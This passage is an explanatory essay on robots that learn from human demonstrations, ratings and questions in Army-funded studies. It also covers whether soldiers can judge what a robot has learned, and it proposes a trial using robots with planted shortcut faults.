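People take time to react, so the weight $w$ spreads each rating over the actions from about 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. At 20 frames a second, that is roughly 76 frames, most of which may have had little to do with the result.

The trainers played two games, practiced giving ratings for ten minutes, and then trained a new program for 15 minutes. Six of the nine programs bowled better than their trainers. Conant (2018), in *Researchers develop new tools to train robots*, calls the trainers amateurs, so this is good evidence that people can teach a skill they lack.

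The trainers didn't have to know how the program got its results. Warnell and colleagues noticed that trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before giving a rating. A teacher who rated results this way would rate every stop at a barrier with a cone "good", whichever rule the vehicle followed. The experiment also used the same game for training and scoring, so nobody had to predict what the program would do in an unfamiliar game.

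### A robot that asks what things are

A robot could reduce some misunderstandings by asking about unfamiliar objects. *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution* (Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that had people play the robot to find out which questions work. Twenty-two participants steered a virtual robot around a spacecraft and put away six tools with made-up names, such as "megaband module." They could question a "commander," an experimenter following a script.

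Half of the participants' typed messages were open questions, such as what or where something was, and 15% were yes-or-no questions. They needed an average of 1.72 questions to settle what an instruction referred to, fewer than the roughly three the researchers had expected. They asked about color more than any other feature, although only half of the tool types varied in color.

The researchers then built a model that gives priority to questions likely to remove the most uncertainty. When three tools are equally likely to be the right one, asking about color removes all the uncertainty if each tool is a different color, and none if they are all red. The model did better than a simpler one that works through a fixed set of blanks to fill in.

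A robot's question can show a soldier what it is paying attention to. If it asks what color the tool is and she answers "red," she has reason to check that it doesn't later fetch a different red tool. Her answer could also teach the robot to identify the tool by color alone.

In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army research enables robots to learn new concepts* (2021), Gervits calls the approach "inherently explainable" because the questions come from the robot's own record of what it does and doesn't know. That is plausible for gaps the robot has recorded, but a vehicle that follows the cone rule with high confidence has no gap to ask about. At that point, the Army had demonstrated the questioning robot only in a virtual environment, but it planned physical tests.

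### What came of the running estimate?

The Army's project with the University of Texas at Austin came closest to addressing the soldier's decision about using a robot. Researchers planned a robot that would continually estimate its own ability. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory expected that soldiers who understood how confident the robot was could make informed choices about using it. The three-year project began in 2020, with plans to start in simulation and move to a Clearpath Warthog, a wheeled ground robot, by mid-2022.

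Lennon (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with High-Level Task Information (Year 1)*, reports that the team trained a simulated robot to prefer some terrain and avoid forbidden areas, but its behavior was "not reliable." The cause might have been changing terrain labels, or the learning might not have carried over between places. The team also tried neural networks that learned their own features, but these needed 2,000 to 10,000 examples on a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and the simulated Camp Lejeune site would need a grid of about 250 by 250. The team dropped that approach and made transfer between environments a priority for the second year.

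Lennon also explains why demonstrations must be supplemented with written rules. A good driver avoids both mildly inconvenient ground and deadly ground, so the robot can't learn the difference from her driving.

Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, put such a rule into practice with a simulated Warthog in a village. An expert gave ten demonstrations and preferred to avoid gravel, but often drove over it anyway. The researchers therefore added a requirement:

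$$\Pr(\text{no gravel until the goal}) \ge 0.9$$

The robot avoided the gravel only when it had this rule. So a readable rule can override something wrong that the robot learned from the demonstrations, provided someone knows that gravel is the problem.

The 0.9 is a target that the software meets within its own model of the world, not the running estimate the Army had described. Djeumou and colleagues assume the model correctly describes how the robot moves and how often it mislabels terrain. If the real sensors make more mistakes than assumed, the robot may drive on gravel more often. Neither Lennon's report nor the Warthog experiment includes a soldier using a confidence estimate to decide whether to deploy a robot.

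### More trust, but no better judgment

| Study | Who taught or took part | What the researchers scored | Test of the teacher's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wigness and colleagues | A human driver, not identified as a soldier | Distance from a person's path | None |
| Xiao and colleagues | One of the researchers | Time, failures and match with the driver's commands | None |
| Warnell and colleagues | Nine trainers | Game score | None |
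| Gervits and colleagues | 22 people playing the robot | Questions asked, time and tools placed correctly | None, since an experimenter gave the instructions |
| Djeumou and colleagues, Warthog experiment | An expert driver | Reward and route in simulation | None |

The first three studies didn't report ratings of trust or workload either. The newest of the five studies dates from January 2023, so these studies can't show what later military exercises measured.

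Trust ratings would be useful, but they wouldn't show whether soldiers can tell what a robot has learned. An impressive presentation could raise soldiers' trust in sound and faulty robots alike.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty robots rejected | 60% | 40% |
| Sound robots rejected | 30% | 15% |

The soldiers trust the robots more after the presentation and reject fewer of both kinds. To see whether their judgment improved, researchers can use a standard measure of how well people tell two things apart:

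$$d' = z(\text{faulty rejected}) - z(\text{sound rejected})$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A $d'$ of 0 means guessing. Here it is 0.78 both before and after, so the soldiers have become more willing to accept robots without getting better at telling which ones are faulty.

Workload ratings can mislead too. A soldier may find supervision easier because she understands the robot, or because she has stopped checking it.

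### A trial that would answer the question

Researchers could settle much of this by giving soldiers robots with known faults and asking them which ones are fit to use. The soldiers should be those who would use such robots in their jobs, and they should teach the robots themselves.

In the vehicle example, each soldier demonstrates stopping at barriers on a training ground where every barrier has a cone. Engineers then train two policies on her demonstrations. They add examples of stopping at barriers without cones to train the sound policy, and examples of driving on at barriers without cones and stopping at cones without barriers to train the faulty one. Both policies should stop at every barrier on her training ground, and a coin toss decides which one she gets.

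The engineers need to check both policies on a hidden course, as Adebayo and colleagues checked that the faults they planted were present. If the soldier's corrections lead to retraining, the engineers should check again at the end, because she may have repaired the fault. In that case it would be unfair to count her approval as a mistake.

Each soldier could teach four tasks with different possible shortcuts, such as grass at a road edge or a steady pace in a counting task. She wouldn't find out which robots were faulty until the end, so she couldn't just learn to look for cones.

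The trial could compare the four views directly, with the same time limit for everyone:

- One group watches the robot and corrects it.
- A second group also reads a summary of the learned rule.
- A third group instead sees example runs that software has chosen to reveal what the robot learned.
- In the fourth group, soldiers teach but trained specialists make the decision.

Whoever decides whether the robot is fit to use should give that decision first, then describe the robot's rule in their own words. Researchers should ask for predictions in new situations, including bare barriers, only after that, because those questions could reveal the fault. Ratings of trust and workload can come last. Approved robots would then drive a realistic course with foam barriers.

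Suppose one method catches 50% of faulty robots and another catches 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 58 faulty robots per group. If each soldier teaches four robots and half are faulty, that means 29 soldiers per group, or 116 in total. The real number would be somewhat higher because decisions about the same soldier's robots aren't independent.

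The results would also help commanders decide whether a soldier's approval is enough. Suppose soldiers using the best method reject 75% of faulty robots and 10% of sound ones. If one robot in ten is faulty in normal use, about 3% of the approved robots would still be faulty. That rate might be fine for robots carrying water around a camp but not for robots driving near people.

Planted faults may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones, so the researchers should also train some robots only on the soldiers' demonstrations, identify which robots learned a wrong rule, and test whether anyone rejects those robots.
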